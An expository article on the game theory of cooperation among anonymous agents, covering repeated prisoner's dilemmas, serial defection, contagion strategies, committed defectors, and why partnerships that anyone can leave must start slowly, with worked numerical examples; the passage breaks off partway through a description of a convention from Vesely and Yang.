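# Cooperation among Anonymous Agents: Designing Incentives and Computing the Best Stable Outcome

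## Why does anonymity undermine cooperation?

In game theory, an agent, or player, is a person, firm or program that chooses actions to raise its own payoff. Agents are anonymous when none of them can link a partner to that partner's past conduct. Self-interested agents often deal honestly because they expect that anyone they cheat will stop cooperating with them. When agents are anonymous, a cheater can move on to a new partner who knows nothing about the last victim. Employers and workers, research collaborators and couples all face a version of this problem, since either side can end the relationship and look elsewhere. Berker and Conitzer (2024), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, think the problem is especially relevant to AI agents such as trading bots, which may be able to conceal their identities more easily than people can.

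### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of the temptation to cheat is the prisoner's dilemma. Its discovery usually goes to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners, each of whom does better by confessing whatever the other does. In general form, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

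| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Defect | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

One can read the payoffs as a trade in which a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the partner 2. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cooperates, the defector gains 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

Defecting earns 2 instead of 1 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. Each player therefore gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, both get 0 when they could have had 1. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, or stable outcome. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could raise their payoff from 1 to 2 by defecting. Games in which each player gains by defecting, though all do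 better if all cooperate, are called social dilemmas.

### How repetition makes cooperation pay

The incentives change when the same two people play repeatedly. In a repeated game, they play a single-round game, called the stage game, over many rounds, and each can base the next choice on what has happened so far. If they know which round is the last, both should defect in it, since nothing follows. Their choices in the round before then can't affect the last round, so both should defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument depends on a known last round, so it doesn't apply if no round is ever certain to be the last.

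Game theorists usually model an open-ended relationship with a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next round's payoff relative to this round's. A payoff of 1 in every round is then worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). The discount factor can reflect impatience or the chance that the game continues for another round. If it reflects the chance of continuing, δ is high between people who expect to keep meeting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this as one explanation of why people are more courteous in a village than in a metropolis.

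Suppose both players now adopt grim trigger: cooperate until the partner defects, then defect forever. John Nash had already described this strategy in his comments on a draft of Flood's report, and had noted that it forms an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end. To check this for the payoffs above, compare what a player gets from the two available courses, given that the partner follows grim trigger:

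- Cooperating in every round yields 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).
- Defecting now yields 2, and then at best 0 in every later round, because the partner never cooperates again.

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 1/2. The same condition applies to a player who waits until a later round to defect, because both payoffs shrink by the same factor. If δ is the probability that the relationship continues after each round, the condition is quite mild, because it holds even for a relationship that lasts only two rounds on average.

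Patient players can sustain cooperation without permanent punishment. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a set of course notes hosted at Northwestern University, analyzes the same game with 1 added to every payoff, which leaves the comparisons unchanged. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's previous move, also works from δ = 1/2. Shorter punishments require more patience. If players punish a defection for three rounds and then forgive it, δ must be at least about 0.544, and with two rounds, about 0.618. The notes also point out a flaw in grim trigger as usually stated, which is that a player who has just defected is supposed to go back to cooperating even though the partner will now defect forever. If a defection by either player instead sends both into permanent defection, the plan remains an equilibrium even after someone has departed from it, a stronger property called subgame perfection.

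The general result behind these examples is the folk theorem, early versions of which several researchers developed in the 1970s. In the prisoner's dilemma, it covers any pair of average payoffs that the players could reach by some mixture of the four outcomes and that gives each of them more than 0, the payoff from mutual defection. If δ is close enough to 1, the repeated game has an equilibrium with those average payoffs. Mutual cooperation, worth 1 to each player, meets these conditions, and so does taking turns exploiting each other, which averages about 0.5 each. Permanent defection is an equilibrium at any δ. In other games, the minmax payoff replaces 0; it is the lowest payoff to which opponents can hold a player who responds as well as possible. The theorem describes what patient players could sustain, but it does not determine which equilibrium they will reach.

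This reasoning does not depend on the group being small. According to the survey *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), threats like grim trigger can sustain cooperation when the one-time gain from deviating is no larger than δ/(1 − δ) times the loss in each later round, a condition that does not include the number of players. Wolitzky observes that if everyone could see everyone else's actions, there would be no obvious reason for cooperation to be harder in a larger group. However, people in large groups usually lack that information.

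### The serial defector

Now suppose either player can leave after any round and start again with a new partner, who cannot find out what happened before. Everybody still plays grim trigger, so everybody cooperates with a new partner in the first round. A player who instead defects, leaves at once and repeats this with each new partner gets 2 every round, while a cooperator gets 1. Berker and Conitzer call such players "serial defectors".

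Making players more patient does not remove the incentive to defect. At a discount factor of δ = 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 10 and serial defection is worth 20. At δ = 0.99, they are worth 100 and 200. Serial defection is worth twice as much at every discount factor, and the absolute gap widens as players care more about the future.

A short calculation shows where the old argument breaks. Let W be the value, from next round on, of staying in a cooperative relationship, and let V be the value of whatever follows a defection. Cooperating now yields 1 + δW and defecting yields 2 + δV, so a player cooperates only if

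δ(W − V) ≥ 1.

With a fixed partner who plays grim trigger, V is 0 and W is 1/(1 − δ), which again gives the threshold of 1/2. With free departure, V is the value of a new relationship. If new partners cooperate from the first round, a new relationship is worth exactly as much as the old one, so the left side is 0 and the condition fails for every discount factor. Wolitzky likewise finds that in a large population whose members rematch immediately, no equilibrium has everyone cooperating in every period, because cooperation requires that a player who keeps a partner expect a strictly higher payoff than one who has just lost a partner.

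Tougher retaliation does not help either. Berker and Conitzer note that leaving a defector is already the most effective punishment available, since anyone facing something worse would leave. The serial defector earns 2 per round only as long as others cooperate. Once everyone does the same, everyone earns 0, as in the one-round dilemma.

Evidence from outside the model also suggests that anonymity undermines cooperation. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) cites the file-sharing network Gnutella as a case where anonymity did harm. *Free riding on Gnutella* (Adar and Huberman, 2000) sampled the network's traffic for 24 hours and found that almost 70% of users shared no files, while the top 1% of sharing hosts returned nearly half of all responses. This shows how common free riding was, but not how much of it was due to anonymity, since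 there was no comparable network of identified users to compare it with.

In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), human groups played Clean Up, a computer game in which players must take time to clean a shared river. They contributed significantly more, and earned more collectively, when players were identifiable. An older laboratory study in Kampala, which Wolitzky reviews, asked people to divide money with a stranger. Givers favoured members of their own ethnic group only when the recipient could see who the giver was, which fits fear of later punishment better than fellow feeling. Neither experiment let people escape a partner by moving to the next one, so both bear only on the effect of being recognised.

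### Four kinds of anonymity

"Anonymous" covers several situations in this literature, and results for one often fail in another.

Under random matching, each player is paired with a newly drawn partner every round and learns nothing about that partner's identity or record. A player who defects has no relationship to lose, and the victim cannot find the defector again. Defecting can hurt the defector only indirectly, if the victim treats later partners worse and the bad treatment spreads until it reaches the defector.

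In a severable partnership, two players remember everything that happens between them until they part, when both return to the pool with no visible past. Serial defectors belong to this setting, which Wolitzky describes as a hybrid. Players can escape the consequences of deviating by leaving, which they couldn't do in a fixed pair, but the prospect of staying together gives them a reason to behave well that random matching lacks.

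Online platforms often combine public records with pseudonyms that users can replace. In Friedman and Resnick's model, everyone can look up an identifier's full history, but a player can take a new identifier at no cost, and nobody can tell that player from a true newcomer. Dropping a bad name resembles leaving a partner, but Friedman and Resnick stress that the cheated player keeps a good record and loses nothing when the cheater disappears, whereas both sides start again from the beginning when a severable partnership ends.

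Under near-anonymity, players can see a little of a partner's past, perhaps the last few actions or a single mark. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025) studies a nearly minimal case, in which a young player who defects against a cooperating older one receives a stigma, one bit of information that only the next partner sees. If the record-keeper always clears the stigma, every strategic young player defects, so in that model the stigma provides their whole incentive to cooperate. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) point out in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* that more elaborate reputations require working channels of communication and a shared understanding of what counts as good or bad conduct.

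### Changing the game or making the best of it

One response to this problem is incentive design, which changes the rules, payments or information so that self-interested players cooperate. Friedman and Resnick, for example, consider entry fees and identifiers that each person can obtain only once. *CoopEval* (2026) compares mechanisms for sustaining cooperation among language-model agents in four social dilemmas.

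To sustain cooperation, a designer needs δ(W − V) ≥ 1. Suppose players pay a fee F whenever they start with a new partner, who then cooperates from the first round. A player who leaves has to pay F again, so W − V = F, and cooperation holds if δF ≥ 1. At δ = 0.9, a fee of about 1.11 is enough.

The other aim is to find the most cooperative equilibrium of a fixed game. Without a fee, any gap between W and V has to come from how the players agree to treat one another, for instance by starting each new relationship with a period of low payoffs. Honest players receive these low payoffs too, so Berker and Conitzer ask how to maximize the payoff from the agreed sequence of actions while ensuring that nobody gains by breaking it.

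After the Gnutella example, Fleischmann and colleagues mention several strands of research on encouraging cooperation in anonymous settings. They themselves want to understand and compute "the most cooperative stable outcome" that the given game permits, not necessarily to work out how to incentivise cooperation. They also distinguish their work from the folk theorem, which usually shows that suitable equilibria exist. They assume existence and search for the best equilibrium, which they describe as finding the least severe punishment that still deters deviation.

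Friedman and Resnick pursue both aims in one paper. They first prove a limit on how much cooperation any equilibrium can sustain in a large population when names are free and players occasionally make mistakes. They then consider fees and permanent identifiers. Such rule changes could increase cooperation by at most the difference between that limit and full cooperation.

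## Can randomly matched strangers sustain cooperation?

Under random matching, a defector can be punished only if the victim treats later partners worse and this treatment spreads until it reaches the defector. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that this threat can sustain cooperation even when players know only their own experience. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) extended the result to every prisoner's dilemma and found a way for the population to recover from mistakes. Both papers assume that all players are rational, and in large populations the result depends heavily on that assumption.

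### How a defection spreads

An even number N of players split into random pairs each round. They play the prisoner's dilemma as before, except that a player who defects against a cooperator now gets 1 + G and the cooperator gets −L, where G and L are positive. Earlier, G and L were both 1. Players see only what happens in their own matches.

Kandori's contagion strategy adapts grim trigger to this setting. Everyone starts by cooperating. A player who experiences any defection, including their own, defects against every later partner.

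Suppose Ann defects against Ben while everyone else is cooperating. In the next round Ann and Ben both defect, and unless they meet each other again, they turn two more players into defectors. The number of defectors can at most double each round, so in a population of 1,000, defection takes at least ten rounds to reach everybody. It usually takes longer, because defectors increasingly meet one another. As defection spreads, Ann becomes less likely to meet a player who still cooperates.

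In a population of four, it is easy to work out how patient Ann must be for this threat to deter her. With G = L = 1, Ann gets 2 in the first round. In each later round, there is a 1/3 chance that Ann and Ben meet, in which case Ann gets 0 and the other two go on cooperating with each other. With probability 2/3, Ann and Ben meet the other two players. Ann then gets 2 once more, and everyone defects from then on. If V is the value to Ann of everything after the first round, measured from the second round, then

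V = (1/3)δV + (2/3) · 2, which gives V = 4/(3 − δ).

Ann does not gain by defecting if 2 + δV ≤ 1/(1 − δ), which holds when δ is at least about 0.69. In a fixed pair, δ = 1/2 was enough. The threat is weaker among four players because the consequences of Ann's defection take longer to reach her.

The delay grows slowly with the size of the population because the number of defectors rises exponentially at first. Wolitzky notes that contagion therefore deters defection whenever (1 − δ) log N is close to 0. For any fixed δ below 1, though, a player in a large enough population gains by defecting, because many rounds pass before the contagion returns to that player.

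### Why a victim would punish

The threat deters Ann only if Ben would carry it out, and Ben may not want to. Defecting raises Ben's payoff in the current round but speeds up a contagion that will later hurt him. *Lecture 16*, Pei's (2023) course slides on these models, considers a player who meets a defector in the first round. This player can infer that hardly anyone else has started defecting, and may prefer to keep cooperating to slow the spread.

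Nash equilibrium does not rule out such empty threats, because nobody has to punish while everyone follows the plan. Sequential equilibrium, like subgame perfection, also requires players to want to follow the plan after somebody has broken it, given what they could reasonably believe at that point. Kandori met this standard by assuming a large L. If players lose enough by cooperating with a defector, a player who has seen one defection will not risk cooperating again. But the L required becomes implausibly large as the population grows.

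Ellison instead made the punishment milder. After every round, all players observe the same random number between 0 and 1. If it falls below a cutoff q, players who have experienced a defection keep defecting. Otherwise there is an amnesty, and everyone goes back to cooperating. Kandori's strategy is the special case q = 1, where there are no amnesties.

A higher q makes players more reluctant to start a contagion, but it also makes victims more reluctant to spread one. Ellison chose q so that a player in a fully cooperative population is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Players who have already met a defector then prefer to defect, because an extra defector does them less harm when others are already defecting. The extra defector hurts a player only if that player later meets someone who would otherwise still be cooperating, which happens less often the more defectors there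 already are.

Ben does not know whether the current partner has already turned, but defecting is better in both cases:

- If the partner is already defecting, Ben avoids losing L by defecting too, and the contagion spreads no further than it would have.
- If the partner is still cooperating, Ben gains G, just as Ann did, but does less damage to the future than Ann did because the contagion is already under way.

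A suitable q exists if players are patient enough. The loss from starting a contagion, relative to a single round's payoff, depends on δ and q only through their product. So if permanent punishment is just enough to deter defection at some discount factor δ̂, a more patient population can set q = δ̂/δ. In the four-player example, δ̂ is about 0.69, so at δ = 0.9 the cutoff q is about 0.76. An amnesty then follows each round with probability 24%, and a defection leads to about three rounds of punishment on average. In a group this small, victims would be willing to punish even without amnesties, but the amnesties let the group recover.

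Ellison also showed that players can do without the shared random number by dividing the rounds among several separate games and keeping the contagion in each from affecting the others. At δ = 0.99, for example, they could divide the rounds among 37 games, with rounds 1, 38, 75 and so on forming the first game and rounds 2, 39, 76 and so on forming the second. Within each game, the discount factor from one round to the next is 0.99³⁷, or about 0.69, so patient players behave as less patient ones would. Wolitzky considers the realism of both methods debatable, since they require a population of strangers to coordinate on a random number or a schedule.

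### Mistakes

Under Kandori's strategy, a single accidental defection eventually ends all cooperation. Kandori thought this fragility might be the main reason "we do not observe such a norm very often". Ellison's amnesties make cooperation much more robust. Suppose each player defects by accident with a small probability ε in every round, independently of what happened before. As players become more patient, the average time before cooperation restarts approaches a finite number, so the population cooperates in almost every round if accidents are rare enough. Pei notes that when players use separate interleaved games instead of a shared lottery, cooperation does break down in the long run, though payoffs still come close to 1 if players are very patient and accidents are very rare.

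This result holds for a fixed population as accidents become rarer, but not if the population grows while the expected number of accidents per round, Nε, stays the same. With 1,000 players and an accident rate of one in a thousand, somebody defects by mistake in about 63% of rounds, so a new contagion would often begin soon after the last amnesty.

Laboratory experiments have had mixed results on whether people behave this way. When experimenters compared fixed pairs with players who changed partners at random, the fixed pairs came to cooperate as they gained experience, but the strangers did not. In groups of only four, however, anonymous strangers have sustained substantial cooperation. The theory allows for both results because permanent defection is always an equilibrium, even when cooperation is one too.

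### Other games and other outcomes

Contagion works in the prisoner's dilemma partly because defecting always raises a player's immediate payoff. In many other games, punishing is costly in itself. Pei's example is a market where sellers choose between high and low effort and buyers decide whether to trust them:

| | Buyer trusts | Buyer does not trust |
|---|---|---|
| Seller makes high effort | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
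| Seller makes low effort | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A buyer who is cheated in the first round still expects high effort from the next seller. Refusing to trust that seller would immediately lower the buyer's payoff by 1 and spread the contagion. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) solve this problem by delaying the punishment. In Pei's account, play starts with a long phase of high effort and trust, during which buyers do not react to cheating. In the second phase, sellers make low effort while buyers are still supposed to trust them. Both sides then return to high effort and trust permanently. A buyer who has seen cheating stops trusting when the second phase begins. By then, the buyer believes that the cheating started long ago and that many others know of it, so refusing to trust would do little to spread the contagion further. The construction requires a large enough population and very patient players.

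In 2020 Joyee Deb, Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky proved a full folk theorem for anonymous random matching. Sufficiently patient players can reach any combination of average payoffs that is feasible without recognising partners and gives each player more than the minmax payoff. The theorem requires the set of such combinations to have full dimension. It covers unequal outcomes, such as one in which a particular player always defects and everybody else cooperates. It does not cover an outcome in which everyone defects only against that player, because nobody could tell when they had met that player.

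Their proof does not rely on contagion. As Wolitzky explains, even anonymous players can have individual incentives. Suppose the plan is for player 1 to defect throughout a block of rounds while everyone else cooperates. If player 2 secretly defects too, there are two defectors instead of one, and the others can detect the difference statistically over a long enough block. This inference works when everyone knows how many defectors to expect.

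*Cooperation and Community Responsibility* (Deb, 2008) proves an earlier theorem for two communities, such as buyers and sellers, whose members meet at random and announce a name before playing. Nobody can verify these names. Honest players keep a separate record of play with each name they meet. To catch impostors, each pair uses its second meeting in every block of meetings as a "signature" round, in which the correct action depends on the actions the two chose at random in their previous meeting. An impostor doesn't know those actions and will sometimes play the wrong signature.

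A player who sees a wrong signature knows that someone has lied but not who, so the player punishes every member of the other community. Deb compares this to medieval Europe, where a creditor could hold a whole village liable for one member's default. The victim loses nothing by punishing, because the strategies make each player indifferent, at the start of every block, between treating a partner well and treating them badly. In any two-player game, these strategies let sufficiently patient players achieve any feasible payoffs that are above the minmax level and equal for members of the same community.

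### When some players always defect

All these results assume that everyone will follow the equilibrium if it is in their interest. Ellison already noted that if even one player were "crazy" and always defected, contagion would not support cooperation. An amnesty helps after an isolated accident, but a permanent defector starts the contagion again in the next round.

Game theorists call a player who always takes the same action a commitment type. Suppose each of 1,000 players independently has a 10% chance of being committed to defecting. The chance that there are no such players is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10⁴⁶, so simple contagion is virtually certain to fail. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) proves the much stronger result that in a large enough population, no strategy can sustain more than a negligible amount of cooperation.

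Their theorem requires the number of commitment types to have a "smooth" distribution, which means roughly that n of them is about as likely as n + 1. Let qₙ be the probability, for a rational player, that n of the other players are committed. Let Δ be the distance between this distribution and the same distribution shifted up by one, measured as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any set of outcomes. The distribution is smooth if Δ goes to 0 as the population grows. When players' types are independent, Δ is the probability of the most likely value of n, which is about 0.042 in the example.

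The central argument, their Lemma 1, considers a rational player who secretly defects in every round:

1. If n other players are committed, the population now behaves exactly as it would with n + 1 committed players and no deviation. The deviator therefore earns what a committed player earns in equilibrium when there are n + 1 of them.
2. Because the distribution is smooth, there being one more apparent defector makes little difference on average. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the deviator's expected payoff is at most Δ lower than what committed players earn when averaged over the original distribution.
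3. In equilibrium, the deviation must not pay. So a rational player's expected payoff must be at least what committed players earn on that average, minus Δ.

In symbols, if uₙᴿ and uₙᴮ are the average payoffs of rational and committed players when there are n committed players,

Σ qₙuₙᴿ ≥ Σ qₙuₙᴮ − Δ.

Rational players cannot earn much less than committed ones, but they earn less every time they cooperate, because defection is "pairwise dominant" in this game. An action is pairwise dominant if whoever takes it earns more than anyone taking a different action in the same round, by at least some amount c > 0, whatever the remaining players do. If rational players cooperated often, they would earn much less than committed players, contradicting the lemma. Rational players can therefore cooperate in at most a share (1 + c)/c × Δ of rounds, weighted by the discount factor.

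Theorem 1 turns this into a limit on welfare. Let U be the average payoff in any Nash equilibrium, U* the payoff when everyone defects, z the probability that a given player is committed, and b the largest effect on total payoffs of one player's switching away from defection. Then

|U − U*| ≤ (1 − z) · b · (1 + c)/c · Δ.

Applying this to the 1,000 players with G = L = 1 requires rescaling the payoffs from [−1, 2] to [0, 1]. Mutual defection is then worth 1/3 and mutual cooperation 2/3, with c ≈ 0.334 and b = 1/3. The bound is 0.9 × 1/3 × 3.99 × 0.042, or about 0.05. The average payoff would rise by 0.333 if everyone cooperated and by 0.3 if only the rational players did. Any equilibrium can therefore achieve at most about 17% of the gain that the rational players could produce by always cooperating.

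The same formula gives the following limits when 10% of players are committed on average:

| Players | Δ | Most often that rational players can cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.285 | no limit |
| 100 | 0.132 | 52% of rounds |
| 1,000 | 0.042 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 0.013 | 5% |

These are upper limits, and actual equilibria may do worse. *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, an earlier working paper by Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), gives a simpler bound that is tighter here. A rational player's average payoff, measured in the original payoffs, is at most (1 + G)/min{G, L} × Δ. For 1,000 players this is 0.084, compared with the 0.8 that rational players would average if they all cooperated. For 20 players it is 0.57, so the theorem is not very informative about small groups.

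### Why patience does not help

Neither bound depends on the discount factor, because patience helps only if defecting makes the future worse, and here it hardly does. The number of committed players in the example has a standard deviation of about 9.5, so a population with 101 defectors is not unusual. Even if everybody could see every action, they could not tell whether the 101st defector was committed or a rational player imitating a committed one. They also could not single out that defector, because players do not know whom they are meeting.

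The working paper describes cooperation among anonymous players as a public good, because a player who cooperates benefits all the others equally in expectation. Each rational player cooperates only if one more defector would noticeably reduce total cooperation. But total cooperation is limited, so it can't fall noticeably with every additional defector from 70 to 130.

Uncertainty about the number of defectors does more harm than the number itself. Sugaya and Wolitzky expect, but have not proved, that if everyone knew that exactly 100 of the 1,000 players were committed, very patient rational players could cooperate all the time and earn about 0.8 each, since a 101st defector would eventually be detected. If a large population instead contains one committed player on average, Δ is about 0.37 and does not shrink as the population grows. Contagion still works when there is no committed player,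 which is about 37% of the time.

Ellison's robustness result and this impossibility result are consistent because they take limits in a different order. Ellison fixed the population, made players very patient and then made accidents very rare. Sugaya and Wolitzky fix the probability of commitment and let the population grow, however patient the players are. The two results also assume different kinds of error. Players who defect by independent accidents will almost certainly cooperate after an amnesty, but committed players will not, and somebody who has met many defectors may reasonably expect to meet more.

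The second order seems more relevant to a large society, since there is little reason to expect the share of uncooperative people to vanish as the society grows. The working paper finds that even independent accidents matter more than Ellison's analysis suggests. At any fixed accident rate, cooperation collapses in large populations if (1 − δ)N^(1/4) grows without limit, whereas without accidents contagion needs only that (1 − δ) log N be small. According to the paper, this difference may show up only in very large groups.

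### Smaller groups

One way to avoid the problem is to split the population into smaller groups, which are less likely to contain a committed defector. But their members miss opportunities to trade with outsiders. The working paper models this loss by assuming that players find trading partners at a rate proportional to the size of their group. If each player is a committed defector with probability ε, a group of very patient players using contagion then does best with about 1/ε members.

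With ε = 10%, this means groups of ten. Such a group has a 35% chance of containing no committed defector, in which case it cooperates indefinitely. In a group of 50, the chance falls to about 0.5%, a drop that far outweighs the fivefold increase in trade. Better strategies than contagion might make larger groups worthwhile. For these payoffs, Sugaya and Wolitzky calculate that the optimal size would be about 20 if players could earn the most possible without anyone wanting to defect, even after learning how many others are committed defectors. They conjecture that players could get arbitrarily close to that maximum.

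In this model, fear of meeting a committed defector explains why people trust only those close to them, even when they are extremely patient. The usual explanation is instead that they meet outsiders too rarely for the future to matter. The model predicts that circles of trust will widen when people have less reason for this fear.

### Recognisable partners

If players can recognise each other, they can play grim trigger separately with each partner instead of relying on the community to punish defectors. A committed defector then spoils only their own relationships. But in a large population, any two players rarely meet. Among 1,000 players, a given pair meets once every 999 rounds on average. With G = L = 1 and 10% of players committed to defecting, this strategy requires a discount factor of at least 0.9991.

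Wolitzky reports a later result with Sugaya showing that players cannot manage with much less patience by combining wider punishment with what they know about individuals. If (1 − δ)N is large, average payoffs are again close to those from mutual defection in every equilibrium. In each round, a player learns only whether one partner cooperated, so it takes on the order of N rounds to learn enough about N players to punish the right ones, and by then the punishment is too distant to deter defection.

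Talking to partners can remove this obstacle. In the working paper, players keep a blacklist of people who have defected against rational partners, exchange lists before each round, and defect against anyone listed. News of a defection then reaches nearly everyone in a number of rounds proportional to log N, so cooperation is possible with about as much patience as contagion requires when everyone is rational. But the messages must be detailed enough to identify particular people. If players can choose only from a fixed set of messages, cooperation still fails in large populations unless players are much more patient.

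Cooperation can fail even when players have perfect information about who did what. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, study players who are interchangeable in their roles but recognisable as individuals. They call an action "population dominant" if anyone who takes it earns more than the population average by at least a fixed multiple of the share of players not taking it. If some players are commitment types who always take such an action, and their number follows a smooth distribution, nearly everyone in a large population ends up taking it, however patient they are and whatever they can observe.

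In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with recognisable partners, defecting against everyone is not population dominant, because the others can defect against the defector while cooperating with one another, which leaves the defector's payoff below the average. If everyone sees all actions, sufficiently patient rational players can then always cooperate among themselves. Suppose instead that cooperating lowers the player's payoff by C and raises the partner's by B, but also gives every other player a benefit X. Cooperation is now more valuable to society, but if X is greater than (B − C)/2, it is impossible in a large population with committed defectors. When C = 1 and B = 2, for example, the threshold is X = 0.5. Above the threshold, a defector gains so much from other people's cooperation that nobody can push the defector's payoff below the average.

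The same reasoning applies to funding public goods. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that voluntary contributions fail in large populations even if players can send money to contributors. Someone who neither contributes nor sends money to anyone still does better than average. Contributions become possible if the group can fine people who do not contribute, or if a single wealthy payer, whom everybody knows to be rational, rewards each contributor.

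Committed defectors can even make cooperation easier when players can choose how long to stay together. The working paper cites a 1996 model by Parikshit Ghosh and Debraj Ray in which players are reluctant to cheat a good partner and return to the pool because they might meet such a defector there.

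## Why do relationships that anyone can leave have to start slowly?

When players can keep a good partner, cooperation no longer depends on bad treatment spreading through the whole population. But a new relationship has to be worth less than an established one to deter players from cheating one partner after another. One way to ensure this is to start slowly, with new partners risking little at first and cooperating fully only later.

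### How long the opening phase must last

In a simple example, partners play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and anyone without a partner finds a new one immediately. In each round, both get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Everyone follows the same plan, in which new partners defect for T rounds and then cooperate forever. If either deviates, they separate and each starts the plan again with someone else. The first T rounds yield nothing, so a new relationship is worth V = δᵀ/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor.

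A player in the cooperative phase can carry on, which is worth 1/(1 − δ), or cheat, which yields 2 now and a new relationship from the next round. Cheating does not pay if

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2 + δᵀ⁺¹/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δᵀ⁺¹ ≤ 2δ − 1.

The same condition is equivalent to δ + δ² + … + δᵀ ≥ 1. A cheater gains 1 today and then loses 1 in each of the next T rounds while waiting for the new partner to start cooperating. Nobody gains by breaking the plan during the opening phase, because defecting is already the best reply to defection and leaving would only restart the wait.

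At δ = 0.9, the right-hand side of the first condition is 0.8. One round of defection gives 0.81 on the left, which is slightly too high, and two rounds give 0.729, which meets the condition. So T = 2, and a new relationship is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, compared with 10 if partners could cooperate from the start. One round is never enough in this game, however patient the players are, because a loss of 1 tomorrow always counts for less than a gain of 1 today.

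| Discount factor | Opening rounds needed | Value of a new relationship | Value of immediate cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 4 | 0.15 | 2.08 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.54 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 1.63 | 3.33 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 98 | 100 |

Patience does nothing to deter serial defectors if new partners cooperate at once, but it helps a great deal if relationships begin with an opening phase. Very patient players lose almost nothing by waiting. Two opening rounds are enough when δ is at least about 0.618, and three are enough when it is at least about 0.544. These are the same thresholds as for a fixed pair who punish a defection for two or three rounds and then forgive it. The opening phase with the next partner replaces punishment by the previous one, although honest players have to go through it too.

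### A cost that no arrangement avoids

Other arrangements can make a new relationship less valuable, but all of them face the same upper limit on its value, V. Ghosh and Ray (2023) derive this limit in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements* for a general model of partnerships that either side can end. In the example, an established relationship is worth at most 10 and cheating gains a player 1, so players cooperate only if 0.9 × (10 − V) ≥ 1. V can therefore be at most 8.89. For any discount factor δ, the limit is 1/(1 − δ) − 1/δ.

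The best arrangement makes V as large as possible, but V is also what a cheater gets after leaving. Any improvement in the prospects of honest newcomers therefore helps cheaters too, and if V rose above 8.89, people would do better by cheating.

The plan with two opening rounds falls short of the ceiling because partners can only add or remove whole rounds. Ghosh and Ray show that partners can reach the ceiling exactly if they can vary the stakes. They don't cooperate in the first round, cooperate at an intermediate level in the second, and cooperate at the final level from the third round on. At δ = 0.9, if all payoffs grow in proportion to the stakes, the intermediate level is about 88% of full stakes and the final level is full stakes. A new relationship is then worth 0.9 × 0.877 + 8.1 = 8.89. Other paths, including more gradual ones, do equally well, but every efficient path eventually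 settles at a level of cooperation that maximizes the value of a new relationship.

That final level can be lower than the partners would choose if courts enforced their agreements. Suppose cooperating at level x gives each partner 2x − x² per round, and cheating gains x². Both partners would do best at x = 1, and at δ = 0.9 a fixed pair could sustain it. When they can leave, the most efficient plan stops at x = 0.9. Raising x from 0.9 to 1 would add little to their payoffs but noticeably increase the gain from cheating, so everyone would need a longer opening phase.

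Datta's *Building Trust* (1996) studied borrowers who could run off with a loan and find another lender. In the equilibrium that is best for lenders, average trust rises slowly and never falls. Earlier explanations of slow trust-building relied on lenders not knowing what kind of borrower they faced, but Datta's result doesn't need that uncertainty. Kranton's *The Formation of Cooperative Relationships* (1996) described the poor payoffs at the start of a relationship as a "bond" and showed that simple strategies that start this way achieve as much cooperation as is possible when people are free to leave.

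People can also pay the bond in goods. *Gift giving and the evolution of cooperation* (Carmichael and Macleod, 1997) showed how a custom of exchanging gifts at the start of a relationship can lead to trust. In the example, partners could cooperate from the first round if they began by giving each other gifts costing 1.11. At that price, the gifts would have to be useless. If each were worth 1.11 to the person receiving it, the exchange would cancel out, and a serial defector could start again for free. If each were worth half its cost, each partner would have to spend 2.22. Ghosh and Ray mention expensive engagement rings and lavish business dinners as examples. Exchanging wasteful gifts brings V to the ceiling of 8.89, as does the earlier entry fee of 1.11 if nobody benefits from the money.

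Difficulty in finding a partner has the same effect. If a single player's chance of finding someone in any round is at most 44%, cooperation from the first round is stable at δ = 0.9, since a cheater expects to spend some time alone. Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz used this mechanism in 1984 to explain how unemployment can discourage workers from shirking. For the same reason, customs that make partners harder to find, such as dealing only with members of one's own ethnic group, can help relationships form inside the group.

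### Letting a cheater make amends

In the plans described so far, partners separate after any cheating. Vesely and Yang (2013), in *On Optimal Social Convention in Voluntary Continuation Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that players who can only cooperate or defect often do better if they stay together after one cheats and let the cheater make up for it.

For the example at δ = 0.9, their convention works as follows:

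- New partners each cooperate with probability 4/9. If both cooperate, they do so forever. If both defect, they try again.
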